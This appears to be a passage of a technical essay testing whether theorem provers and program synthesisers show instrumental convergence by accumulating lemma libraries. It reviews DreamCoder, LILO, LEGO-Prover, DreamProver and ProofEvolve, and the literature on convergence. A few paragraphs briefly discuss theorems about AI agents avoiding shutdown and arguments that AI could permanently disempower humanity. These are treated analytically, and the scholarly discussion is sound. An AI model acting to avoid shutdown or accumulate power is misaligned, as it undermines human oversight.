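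Many pairs of options still cannot be ranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking is possible. In the proof for four outcomes, one option lets the agent eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. The other option lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the rest with 1/6. An agent that is happy with all outcomes but one prefers the first option, which is certain to satisfy it, while the second has only a 5/6 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which option most agents choose therefore depends on how many are easy to please. Similarly, whether a library that helps a little everywhere is more powerful than one that helps a lot in one field depends on the targets.

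Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. No lemma library offers that, since lemmas do not change which statements are provable. As with lemmas, one agent's having this kind of power need not leave less for others. In Tarsney's example, everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with any suggestion, so each person has absolute power over the toppings.

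### From useful to worth pursuing

All these definitions concern what would be good to have, but something can be good to have without being worth the effort of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accuses Bostrom of moving too quickly from "good to have" to "worth pursuing". Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many ends, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and would probably fail. The same distinction applies to the investment condition. A lemma is useful if qs is above zero, but it is worth generalising only if the savings also cover r and c. Gallow also describes a counterpart to r, since a larger menu of options takes longer to think about and it can be rational to prefer a short list.

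Some people reply that these drawbacks will be small for a very intelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so the reply relies on an assumption about the agent's desires, which the convergence thesis was not supposed to need. This answer has less force for provers, because the drawbacks and savings are both amounts of computing time, and one can compare them without knowing what else, if anything, the prover wants.

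Gallow also calculates what an agent with random desires would do, assuming that its satisfaction with each possible world is drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about a common average. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, no matter what the acts are. With three or more, it is slightly more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain, though the exact proof assumes that the draws follow a bell curve. The benefit of generalising a lemma depends on uncertain later targets, so this bias may even make the agent less likely to do it.

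But a one-off choice is a poor model of library building, because there is no later choice in which to use the library. When choices come in sequence, Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which is the result most relevant to lemmas. Gallow insists that this is not a bias towards acquiring resources, though the two may coincide in particular decisions. They plausibly coincide when a lemma puts new theorems within reach and is quick to find again. They diverge when the library is so large that a prover with a deadline can finish fewer proofs than before.

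Thorstad breaks the convergence thesis into three claims of increasing strength:

- some things would help with a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of agents would pursue those things;
- they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help almost anyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on the third claim, but the case for treating lemma libraries as an instance of convergence depends only on the first two, so this objection does not refute it. Still, even a prover that spent nine tenths of its time on lemmas would be no evidence for the third claim. Thorstad also notes that Turner's theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues explicitly call the further step to accumulating resources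 a conjecture, so none of their theorems directly predicts that a prover will build a library.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about a real agent by permuting its goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but this doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become a robber. Similarly, even if most permutations of an AI system's goals favour some action, that doesn't show the system was ever likely to have those goals.

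This objection has a fairly good answer for provers. A prover that proves a theorem in number theory today may get one in geometry tomorrow, so the other goals in the average can be jobs the same system will do. The average is then a forecast of its workload, which is what n and q describe. This answer covers only the targets people are likely to enter, weighted by how likely they are. It gives no reason to care about the permutations nobody would ask for. The tests of LEGO-Prover and its successors provide some measurements of how large q is in practice.

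### What a prover loses by waiting

People often gather ordinary resources early because the resources may be gone later. Turner and colleagues also find their clearest cases where an agent faces a choice it cannot reverse, as when it is about to be shut down. By contrast, a prover that puts off a lemma can still prove it later, and no rival can use the lemma up. Proving it now rules out only other uses of the computing time.

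The paper also shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent can get from either of two states to the other in a single step, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. If a prover could add a lemma in one step and delete it in another, and γ were 0.99, already having the lemma would increase its power by at most 0.01, so a patient prover would lose almost nothing by waiting until it needs the lemma.

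Deadlines change this, because the prover can't recover time it has spent. Suppose a prover has 10 units of time for each target, and one target takes 11 units if the prover has to prove a lemma first, or 9 if the lemma is already in its library. The prover will fail if it waits for the target to arrive before proving the lemma. If it proved the lemma during an idle hour the week before, it will succeed with a unit to spare. Storing the lemma lets the prover use idle time to shorten later work. Generalising the lemma in idle time also uses almost nothing beyond electricity, so c in the investment condition falls to nearly zero. In the example at the start of this section, generalising would then be worthwhile if slightly more than one in twenty later targets used the lemma, however few later targets the prover expected.

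## DreamCoder: keeping program parts that shorten many solutions

To apply the investment condition, a prover has to forecast how many later targets will use a lemma. DreamCoder, which writes short programs, instead reviews the tasks it has already solved and keeps pieces of code that would have shortened several of the solutions. These pieces, called functions, play the same role in programs as lemmas do in proofs. DreamProver, a later theorem prover, uses DreamCoder's method.

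### One cycle of waking and sleeping

Ellis and colleagues typically start DreamCoder with a small programming language and 100 to 200 tasks. Most tasks consist of a few examples of inputs and outputs. If [1 2 3] should become [2 4 6] and [4 3 4] should become [8 6 8], the system has to find a program that doubles every number in a list. It then repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. In the waking phase, it takes a random batch of tasks and searches for programs that solve them. It tries the most probable programs first and keeps up to five solutions per task.
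2. In the first sleep phase, abstraction, it rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for parts they share, and adds the best ones to its library until no further addition improves the score.
3. In the second sleep phase, dreaming, it trains a neural network to guess from a task's examples which functions the solution will need.

The network narrows the choice of functions, as the search tool did when it offered the toy prover only 5 lemmas at each step. Since 200 tasks are too few to train a network well, half of its training material comes from "dreams". DreamCoder assembles random programs from its library, runs them, and treats the results as new tasks to solve. In the drawing tasks, its first dreams are mostly single line segments. After twenty cycles they combine shapes stored in the library, so a better library also gives the network better practice.

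### The objective

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for the library L that maximises

P(L) · ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)

The product is over the solved tasks x, and the maximum is over the rewritten forms ρ of each task's solution. For list tasks, P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program ρ gets the examples right and 0 if it doesn't. P(ρ | L) is the probability of producing ρ by drawing functions at random from L, which makes long programs improbable. P(L) is proportional to exp(−λ · size(L)), where size(L) is the total size of the stored functions and λ is a number the researchers choose.

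Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives a cost to minimise (leaving out a constant):

λ · size(L) + Σₓ min [−log P(ρ | L)]

The first term is the size of the library, and the second is the total length of the solutions when written with it. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the same method to descriptions of events, states the objective as the same sum. The 2021 version of DreamCoder also adds a fixed penalty for every function.

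### Two programs and one shared function

An example from Ellis and colleagues shows the trade-off. One task is to double every number in a list, and the other is to subtract 1 from every number. The starting language has no command for going through a list, so the waking phase finds two rather clumsy programs (shown here with plainer names for the operations):

```
(Y (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty (prepend (+ (first xs) (first xs)) (self (rest xs))))))
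(Y (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty (prepend (- (first xs) 1) (self (rest xs))))))
```

Both work the same way. If the list `xs` is empty, the program returns an empty list. Otherwise it changes the first element, `(first xs)`, and puts the result in front of the list it gets by running itself on the remaining elements, `(rest xs)`. The symbol Y allows a program to run itself.

The programs differ only in what they do to the first element. If that operation becomes an argument f, they share a single function, which programmers know as `map`:

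```
map = (λ (f) (Y (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty (prepend (f (first xs)) (self (rest xs)))))))
```

The two solutions then shrink to `(map (λ (z) (+ z z)))` and `(map (λ (z) (- z 1)))`.

Neither original program contains an f, so simply comparing them would not reveal `map`. DreamCoder first has to rewrite "add the first element to itself" as "apply the doubling function to the first element". This example has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which would take centuries to list. DreamCoder represents them all in a few minutes by storing their shared parts only once.

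A simplified count shows why `map` is worth storing. Count every name and number in the code, ignore brackets and the λ's that introduce variables, and set λ in the objective to 1:

| | Nothing stored | Both solutions stored whole | `map` stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| Doubling program | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Subtracting program | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 29 | 20 |

Storing both solutions whole gives a larger total than storing nothing, because the library has to hold all the code removed from the solutions and each solution still needs a call. Storing `map` saves 7 symbols. If DreamCoder had solved only the doubling task, `map` would have raised the total from 14 to 16, and DreamCoder would have left it out. A larger λ makes the test stricter. At λ = 2 the library entry adds 24 and the total is 32, so `map` would not reduce the total until a third program of similar length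 could use it.

### Why the objective does not reward hoarding

Every function in the library has to shorten the solutions by more than it lengthens the library, much as a named claim in Aryal's test has to shorten the proof around it. It also has to make up for the extra bits needed to specify the other functions. If a program is equally likely to use any of 12 functions at each step, specifying one takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits. With a thirteenth function it takes 3.70 bits, so a useless addition makes every solution slightly longer. This added length corresponds to r in the investment condition, the effort of searching a library whether or not it helps. DreamCoder reduces the added length by giving rarely used functions a low probability, but storing a useless function never improves the objective.

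A function could still pass the test by appearing many times in the solution to a single task. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) notes that DreamCoder discards functions that are useful in only one task, to avoid fitting its library too closely to the tasks it has seen. DreamCoder therefore requires something very close to reuse before it keeps a function. Because functions are selected this way, their appearance in several training solutions is no evidence for premise 2, that stored items help with many targets. That evidence has to come from tasks that weren't used to build the library.

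### Results on new tasks

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in six domains: processing lists, editing text, drawing pictures, building towers from blocks, describing patterns in text and fitting curves. For text editing, they trained it on 128 tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 programming competition. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of the test problems before training and 79.6% afterwards. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The competition allowed an hour and eight processors per problem. Under those conditions, its best entrant had solved 82.4%, and DreamCoder solved 84.3%.

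These figures show the combined effect of the library and the network. To separate the two effects, Ellis and colleagues also ran the system without one or the other. The difference was largest in drawing and tower building, where the full system learned to solve nearly all the test tasks and neither reduced version solved more than 60%. The library was therefore much less useful without a network to guide its use, as was the network without a growing library.

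One of the other systems in the comparison added every complete solution it found to its library. DreamCoder solved at least as many test tasks as this system in every domain. This is only modest evidence that selective keeping is better, because the other system also lacked DreamCoder's ability to rewrite solutions and find shared parts in them. A complete program for one task is seldom a useful part of a program for another, so a system that stored a great many small parts might have done better.

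DreamCoder's libraries grew in layers. In the list domain, it composed about 20 functions. It first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, then used that to find the nth largest, and finally used this last function, four layers deep, to sort. Across domains, the depth of the library correlated strongly with the share of tasks solved (r = 0.79), and its size correlated less strongly. But each data point is one cycle of one run, and libraries get deeper as training goes on, so some of the correlation may reflect longer training.

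### Rebuilding the standard list functions

In the tests on lists and text editing, DreamCoder started with `map` and other standard functions. Ellis and colleagues also ran it with only the operator Y and a dozen basic operations from the 1959 programming language Lisp. They gave it 20 exercises typical of introductory programming courses, and left out the neural network because 20 tasks were too few for it to learn much from.

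DreamCoder solved all 20 problems after about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year of computing time. It first rediscovered `fold`, which combines the elements of a list into one result, such as their sum, and then `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It used these two to define all its other recursive functions, including `map`, a function that measures the length of a list, and one that joins two lists element by element. Computer scientists had already shown that `fold` and `unfold` are the most basic operations of this kind.

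EC2, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, ended with 14 stored functions, compared with DreamCoder's 11, but it couldn't solve the harder exercises that involve joining lists. Its functions were less general because its method for finding shared parts was simpler. The larger library was less useful here, although this is a single comparison on 20 tasks.

A similar experiment used 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. DreamCoder learned operations on vectors and then a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Its best run solved 93.3% of the tasks and its average run 84.3%, against 86.6% and 81.1% for EC2, so its average advantage was small. Both experiments show that the objective can lead to functions that people also find fundamental. But DreamCoder built its library from the same tasks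 it was solving, so the experiments don't measure how much those functions help with new tasks.

### Stitch and LILO

DreamCoder's rewriting step becomes very slow on long programs. Bowers and colleagues replaced it with Stitch, a program that builds candidate functions directly. Given three programs that each add 3 to a product, Stitch can start from a blank pattern, fill in "3 + something", and then refine this to "3 + α × β". Each refinement can only reduce the number of places where the pattern fits. Stitch can therefore abandon a line of search once the most it could still save is less than the saving from a pattern it has already found. It scores a function A by the saving that remains after paying for A itself:

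cost(programs) − cost(programs rewritten with A) − cost(A)

On DreamCoder's tasks, Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and generally compressed the programs at least as well. The exception was the list domain, where it sometimes compressed them less because it cannot discover functions like `map` unless another program rewrites the solutions first.

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, combined Stitch with a language model that writes programs from descriptions of the tasks. Because Stitch takes only seconds, LILO can rebuild its whole library from the starting functions in every round, and a function that looked useful early on can drop out. To compare libraries fairly, Grand and colleagues took the finished ones and ran the same search with each, without the language model, on new tasks. The DreamCoder in this comparison is a later version that also uses Stitch and task descriptions:

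| Library | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting functions only | 22.0% | 29.1% | 0.9% |
| DreamCoder's | 41.6% | 91.6% | 30.6% |
| LILO's | 64.3% | 92.6% | 41.1% |

Only the library changes from row to row, so this comparison is stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures for text editing. A well-chosen library makes a very large difference to a search that has no other knowledge of the domain.

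A library helps a language model much less. On text editing, the model solved an average of 76% of the tasks with no library. When Grand and colleagues gave it Stitch's functions, which have names like `fn_42`, the figure fell to 53%. Having another language model write readable names and descriptions for the functions raised it only to 63%. LILO, which also runs a systematic search after the language model, reached 77%, but so did the language model with the same search and no library. The library seemed to help more in drawing, where the figures were 49% with it and 38% without, but results varied so much between LILO's three runs that the difference could easily be chance.

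A likely reason is that the language model had already learned many of the concepts in the library. For example, one of LILO's functions matches any vowel. A blind search would have to find it among 26⁵ combinations of letters, or about 12 million, but a language model has already learned what a vowel is. The model resembles the toy prover that would immediately propose the right lemma again, and so gained only about 6% from storing it. Premise 1, that a proved lemma helps a prover, may therefore hold strongly for one system and barely at all for another with the same library and tasks.

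### Useful for which tasks

DreamCoder's objective measures usefulness by the solutions already found, so it is a good guide to later tasks only if they resemble earlier ones. Bowers and colleagues tested this with 250 programs for drawing nuts and bolts. They used Stitch to build a library of at most ten functions from 80% of the programs, then rewrote the other 20% with it. The programs in the first group became 12.0 times shorter and those in the second 11.6 times shorter, so functions chosen for one group were nearly as useful for the other. But both groups came from the same collection, and *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* does not report how well the nuts-and-bolts library would have compressed programs for building castles.

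Ellis and colleagues say that DreamCoder's training tasks need to form a consistent domain. Functions learned from easy tasks about lists, for example, would not help with hard tasks about graphs. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) examines the harder case where the mix of tasks changes while the learner is still building its abstractions. A function that would have shortened many past solutions may then not be worth learning, while one that would have shortened none of them may be.

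Even for the training tasks, the library depends on which solutions the search happened to find. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) contrasts this with looking for a library in which every task has *some* solution, whether or not the system has found it. DreamCoder moves slightly towards this by keeping up to five solutions per task and considering many rewritings of each.

The functions in DreamCoder's library depended heavily on the tasks it was given. For both drawing and tower building, it began with the same commands for loops and other control flow, plus a pen for drawing and a simulated hand for building. It ended up with functions for polygons, circles and spirals in the drawing run, and for arches, staircases and bridges in the tower run. If this is a form of instrumental convergence, the two runs converged on building a library but not on its contents, and DreamCoder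 built a library in both because people had programmed it to.

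## LEGO-Prover and its successors: whether stored lemmas are reused

DreamCoder keeps a function only if it shortens the solutions to several tasks, so its library stays small. LEGO-Prover, a theorem prover from 2023, stores nearly every lemma it proves without first checking whether the lemma is useful. This makes it a good test of premise 2, that lemmas help with many different targets, and premise 3, that systems gather more lemmas than the current target needs. Anyone with the logs can count how many lemmas the system stored, how many its proofs used, and how many were used again in the proof of a second problem.

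### How LEGO-Prover fills its library

LEGO-Prover (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) turns ordinary proofs into proofs that Isabelle accepts. For each problem, it starts with a statement in Isabelle's language and an English proof written by a person or GPT-4. Two components, a prover and an evolver, run at the same time, and both prompt ChatGPT.

The prover rewrites the English proof as a series of small steps and suggests lemmas that might help. It searches the library for proved lemmas that resemble the problem or these suggestions, adds a handful to the prompt, and has ChatGPT write a complete Isabelle file. Isabelle then checks the file, and lemmas that pass go into the library. The suggested lemmas and the statements of any that fail the check go onto a list of requests.

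The evolver works only on the library. It either tries to prove a request from the list or asks ChatGPT for a variant of a stored lemma, such as one with parameters in place of particular numbers. It keeps the result if Isabelle accepts it and its text differs enough from what is already stored. Eight evolver processes run for every three prover processes, so most processes are building the library rather than proving targets.

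The library has three stores, which hold the proved lemmas, the requests, and the statements of the problems that the system has to solve. Before the evolver writes a variant, it looks up related problems and requests to try to make the variant useful for solving them.

The finished library held 22,532 lemmas. Of these, 10.8% came from the prover's own files, 38.2% from answered requests and 51.1% from variants. More than half of the library therefore consists of lemmas that were not written for any target, which is accumulation on a large scale. Premise 3 clearly holds for LEGO-Prover, but premise 2 is in doubt.

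Wang and colleagues tested the system on miniF2F, a set of 488 high-school competition problems split equally into validation and test sets. It solved 57.0% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 48.0% and 45.5% for the best earlier system. To measure the library's contribution, they compared the full system with a version that had no library, giving each 50 attempts per validation problem instead of 100. The full system solved 50.4% and the reduced one 47.1%, a difference of eight problems. The gap widened as the library grew, which they took as evidence that more lemmas made the prover better. But the reduced version also lacked the evolver, so it did far less computing per problem.

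They also read 135 successful proofs from the validation set. About 24% relied on lemmas from the library, and roughly half of these copied a lemma while the rest imitated one. Lemmas that answered requests made up only 38% of the library but 71% of the copied lemmas, so proofs copied the variants much less often in proportion to their number. This count shows that LEGO-Prover can use the lemmas it stores, but not that any lemma helped with more than one problem.

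### One lemma in two proofs

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) counted separately the lemmas that were stored, used once and reused. They used the logs released by Wang and colleagues, which cover the final, successful attempt on each solved problem. The logs contain 495 of these attempts because the system ran on both halves of miniF2F with both kinds of English proof. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library, appeared in the prompts for these attempts. Exactly one lemma occurs word for word in the proofs of two problems. Matching lemmas by name alone, which allows for small changes to their text, gives six that occur in two proofs and none that occur in three.

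The logs don't rule out that the library helped in other ways. The evolver could have used old lemmas to prove new ones, or the prover could have learned from lemmas without copying them. To test both at once, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the full system. This is weak evidence on its own, because 12 problems is a very small sample and a library built from so few is less likely to be useful.

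Still, it points to another explanation for the gain. The request list gives LEGO-Prover repeated chances to prove a lemma that it failed to prove earlier for the same problem. On this account, the system benefits from working on subgoals, and it would benefit just as much if it discarded them afterwards.

The same paper examines TroVE, a system that stores Python functions for solving word problems. Over 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused a stored function three times. After reading the questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that they were too varied to share much that Python's standard libraries don't already provide. If so, even a system capable of reuse would reuse functions just as rarely on these questions.

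### Copying a lemma and adapting one

Mathematicians often reuse an old argument by adapting it, without citing the original theorem. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, therefore distinguish direct reuse, in which a second proof contains the lemma itself, from soft reuse, in which it contains pieces of the lemma with minor edits. An expanded version of this study, *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026), gives a simple formula for how heavily a proof P draws on a lemma L:

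soft use(L, P) = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|

LCS(L, P) is the longest sequence of symbols that appears in the same order in both texts, possibly with other symbols in between. A score of 1 means that the whole lemma is in the proof. One stored lemma with a score of 0.96 is about products such as

(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) = 3⁸ − 2⁸

and states the same pattern for any number of factors. The prover reproduced it almost exactly in one proof. It is hard to imagine many other competition problems that need it.

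Any two Isabelle proofs share some text, so these scores need a baseline. The 2025 study compared lemmas shown to the prover with lemmas from the same library that were never shown to it. The lemmas it was shown were more likely to closely resemble at least one proof, which is evidence of use, but they were no more likely to closely resemble two. With a strict enough threshold, 30 to 40% of solved problems still showed soft use and none showed soft reuse.

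Comparing texts could miss a heavily paraphrased lemma, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also compared lemmas and proofs by meaning, using a language model's numerical representations of them. A typical lemma was close to one proof and much further from the next closest. This check is crude, but its result is consistent with the others.

The 2026 paper also makes it unlikely that the language models simply ignored the lemmas they were given. Across five models, the prompts for successful attempts contained 1,583 different lemmas. Proofs used 346 of these by name, or about 22%, and reused only four. The prover often used lemmas, but hardly any lemma was relevant to a second problem for which the system retrieved it.

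### The gain at equal cost

If LEGO-Prover hardly ever reused its lemmas, something else must explain its higher scores. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, an earlier method that uses a language model to turn an English proof into an Isabelle proof and keeps no library. Wang and colleagues had given both methods the same number of attempts, but one LEGO-Prover attempt takes 6 to 14 times as much compute, because the prover works in two stages and the evolver runs alongside it. The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems solved, first with LEGO-Prover's usual number of attempts and then with few enough attempts that both methods use about the same compute.

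| Language model | LEGO-Prover, usual attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost | Draft-Sketch-Prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.6% | 15.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 15.7% | 8.2% |

The first three rows come from random samples of 10 or 20% of the test set, so their differences are rough. With GPT-4o mini, LEGO-Prover lost even before the correction, and it scored far below what Wang and colleagues had reported with older models. Rewording the prompts did not help. The finding about reuse also holds in the original logs, so the failure to reproduce the original scores is less troubling.

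Cutting the number of attempts could be unfair to LEGO-Prover, because a library needs time to grow. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison that instead gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts. Draft-Sketch-Prove generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover at every level of spending, although o3-mini was too expensive to run to the full budget. The exception was Llama 3.1, where the extra attempts closed more than half of the gap but LEGO-Prover stayed ahead.

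They then repeated the Llama 3.1 runs three times on the whole test set, with lemmas blocked from passing between problems. LEGO-Prover solved 30.9% of the problems with sharing blocked and 29.0% with sharing allowed. This is much stronger evidence than the experiment on 12 problems. LEGO-Prover has an advantage with this model, but sharing lemmas between problems contributes nothing to it.

The paper also has two examples of reuse that brought no benefit. AgentOptimizer, which learns Python functions from training problems, called these functions when solving new problems. With GPT-4o it solved 64.2% of a set of geometry problems, while the same model without a library solved 66.3% at a fraction of the cost. TroVE, running on Llama 3.1, called a column-summing function 2,326 times in correct attempts at questions about tables. It solved 57.2% of those questions, while plain prompting solved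 64.1% at roughly equal cost. In the investment condition, the share q of tasks that can use such a function is high, but the saving s is close to zero because summing a column takes about one line of Python.

### DreamProver: fewer lemmas, drawn from groups of theorems

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stress that their results do not show that library learning with language models is impossible. One of them, Xujie Si, also co-wrote *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Lean prover in which such learning seems to work. The prover alternates between waking and sleeping phases, as DreamCoder does, but a language model proposes the abstractions and no compression formula scores them.

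In the waking phase, the system tries to prove about 100 training theorems from one area, such as inequalities, using whatever lemmas it has so far. If it can't prove a theorem directly, it writes a sketch with gaps and turns each gap into a smaller theorem. The sleeping phase then works on the theorems it has collected:

1. A language model describes each theorem in words, including its topic, its difficulty and the results that might help to prove it. The system sorts theorems with similar descriptions into clusters.
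2. For each cluster, the model proposes general lemmas that could help to prove the theorems in it. The system discards a proposal if its logical structure resembles none of them.
3. The system drops near-duplicates of lemmas it already has, tries to prove the remaining proposals, and stores those it can prove.
4. When the library is full, the system forgets the lemmas that the waking phases have used least.

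After five such cycles the library has fewer than 100 lemmas, so every prompt can include all of them, and the system can't miss a useful one by failing to retrieve it. Many of the lemmas are textbook results, such as Nesbitt's inequality: a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) is at least 3/2 for positive a, b and c. Unlike the formula for products of powers, this is something people learn when training for mathematics competitions because it comes up often.

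Zhang and colleagues then tested each library on theorems that had played no part in building it:

| Area | Lemmas stored | Lemmas used in test proofs | Test theorems proved | Proofs that use a stored lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 104 of 154 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 of 104 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 26 of 43 | 18 |

Test proofs used 83 of the 155 lemmas. Every lemma came from the training theorems, so each use is on a new target. Counting these uses as reuse is a slightly looser standard than the one for LEGO-Prover, which required the same lemma in two finished proofs. The inequality results also meet the stricter standard, because 71 proofs share 35 lemmas, so each useful lemma appears in at least two test proofs on average. The evidence is weaker for combinatorics, where lemmas were used only 23 times in total and at least 15 of the 19 useful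 lemmas appear in only one test proof each.

DreamProver also proved 61% more theorems on average than Hilbert, a system that splits targets into subgoals but carries no lemmas from one target to the next. Excluding training, it generated about half as many tokens (short pieces of text) as Hilbert. Whether the library still saves tokens once training is included depends on how many theorems it is used for. For inequalities, DreamProver generated 0.51 million tokens per test theorem and Hilbert 0.73 million, a saving of 0.22 million. Building the library took 0.29 million tokens per training theorem, or about 29 million in all, so the savings offset the training after about 132 theorems, and the test had 154. In number theory this takes about 92 theorems, and the test had just over 100. In combinatorics it takes about 85, but the test had only 43.

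These break-even points are pessimistic because they leave out the additional theorems that DreamProver proved. They are also based on the assumption that the whole saving comes from the library, although the two systems search differently.

### What an unselective library does

A cleaner test is to change only the library. Zhang and colleagues did this on the 154 inequality theorems:

| Version | Theorems proved |
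|---|---|
| Full DreamProver | 104 |
| One cycle only | 76 |
| One cycle, no clustering | 53 |
| One cycle, with retrieval similar to LEGO-Prover's | 61 |
| No library | 55 |

The system proves 55 theorems with no library and 53 with a library it has built without clusters or repeated cycles. In the toy prover, useless lemmas could cancel the benefit of a useful one, and something similar seems to happen in this real system. A difference of two theorems could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that an unselective library doesn't help than that it does harm.

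Zhang and colleagues blame the size of the library, which they say makes useful lemmas hard to find. But a system that doesn't compare theorems with one another also produces less general lemmas, so the experiment can't show whether the problem is that there are too many lemmas or that they aren't general enough.

The harm is clearer in experiments where the library is small but awkward to use. In a text-editing test, Stitch's cryptically named functions lowered a language model's score, and TroVE did worse than plain prompting on questions about tables. In both cases, the library mainly gave the model more ways to make mistakes.

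### ProofEvolve: a library that only grows

By contrast, the Lean prover in *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) never deletes anything from its library. It saves the subgoals it proves, even when the target remains unproved. Before storing a result, it removes every assumption the proof did not use and restates what remains for all values of the variables. For example, if it proves that n! + 1 has a prime factor while working under assumptions about n that the proof does not use, it stores the statement for every n. This step alone would not produce the more useful lemma that *every* number larger than 1 has a prime factor, because the stored statement is still about n! + 1.

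When the conclusion of a stored lemma matches a later subgoal, the system can apply the lemma, and any assumptions it can't immediately prove become new subgoals. Ye and colleagues tested this on artificial families of theorems in which each later target builds on lemmas from earlier ones. The system solved 19.8% of the targets when it kept its lemmas from one target to the next, and 7.3% when they emptied its library before each target. The two versions were otherwise identical, so carrying lemmas forward helped. But Ye and colleagues constructed the families so that q would be high, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary targets depend on each other in this way.

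They therefore ran a second experiment on Lean Workbook, a large collection of competition-style problems. A language model, Qwen3.5-397B, attempted 9,584 theorems once each, and its 5,546 successful proofs became the library. The main risk in such a test is that the library contains near copies of the test theorems. Ye and colleagues removed duplicates before setting aside 1,000 theorems for testing. Five Claude models then compared each of these with the 64 most similar library entries, and the researchers excluded the 256 theorems that at least two models flagged as near copies. This is an unusually careful control, although the five models come from one family and may miss the same copies.

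The language model then had a single attempt at each of the remaining 744 theorems. It could not correct its mistakes or split a theorem into subgoals, so only the contents of the prompt varied:

| Examples in the prompt | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.5% |
| 8 chosen at random from the library | 49.6% |
| 8 most relevant, from a library of 1,000 | 52.8% |
| 8 most relevant, from all 5,546 | 53.4% |
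| 64 most relevant, from all 5,546 | 54.8% |

Relevant examples raised scores by about four percentage points, and random ones made no difference. A library of 1,000 proofs was enough for most of the gain. Adding another 4,546 raised scores by 0.6 points, about as much as they varied between repeated runs. Much of this accumulation therefore had no measurable benefit.

This experiment measures something close to soft reuse. The stored theorems appeared only as examples in the prompt, and the model could not cite them by name as it would a Mathlib lemma. Over three runs, there were 351 cases that the model solved with relevant examples but not without them. In 322 of these (91.7%), its proof did not reproduce any of the examples. Ye and colleagues conclude that the library supplies reusable structure rather than ready-made answers.

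However, the figure of 351 overstates the library's effect. The net gain was about 29 theorems per run, or 87 over three runs, so the model must also have failed in about 264 cases that it had solved without examples. Many of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because the model had only one attempt at each theorem.

This luck affects whether the library was worth building. If relevant examples seldom make a theorem harder, those 264 failures, 12% of all cases, are mostly bad luck. A second attempt without the library should then raise the score by about 12 points or more, roughly three times what the library added. Ye and colleagues did not compare the library with a second attempt. Building the library took 9,584 attempts, nearly 13 for each test theorem, so it was not worth building for these 744 theorems alone. It looks much more worthwhile if someone wanted the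 first 5,546 proofs anyway.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is how similar the target problems are to each other. The problems in miniF2F range from routine school algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Wang and colleagues found that many of the problems LEGO-Prover solved were too easy to need a lemma, and hard ones often need a trick specific to that problem. DreamProver learned from inequalities and was then tested on more inequalities.

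Hardware verification is an even more favourable setting. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves in Lean that circuit designs meet their specifications. Of its 63 tasks, 34 concern arithmetic circuits, which have many parts in common. After proving that one kind of adder works, for example, the system stored a general theorem about combining correct blocks into a correct whole. Stored knowledge made later proofs 16.3% shorter and cut verification time by 23.2%. Some of this benefit may come from the written advice on proof strategy that the system stores along with its lemmas.

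The systems also generalise lemmas differently. LEGO-Prover's evolver starts from one lemma and uses a language model to predict which changes would make it more useful. DreamProver starts from a group of theorems that seem to have something in common, which gives some evidence that a lemma will be useful before it is stored. It later checks the stored lemmas against actual use and removes those that fail.

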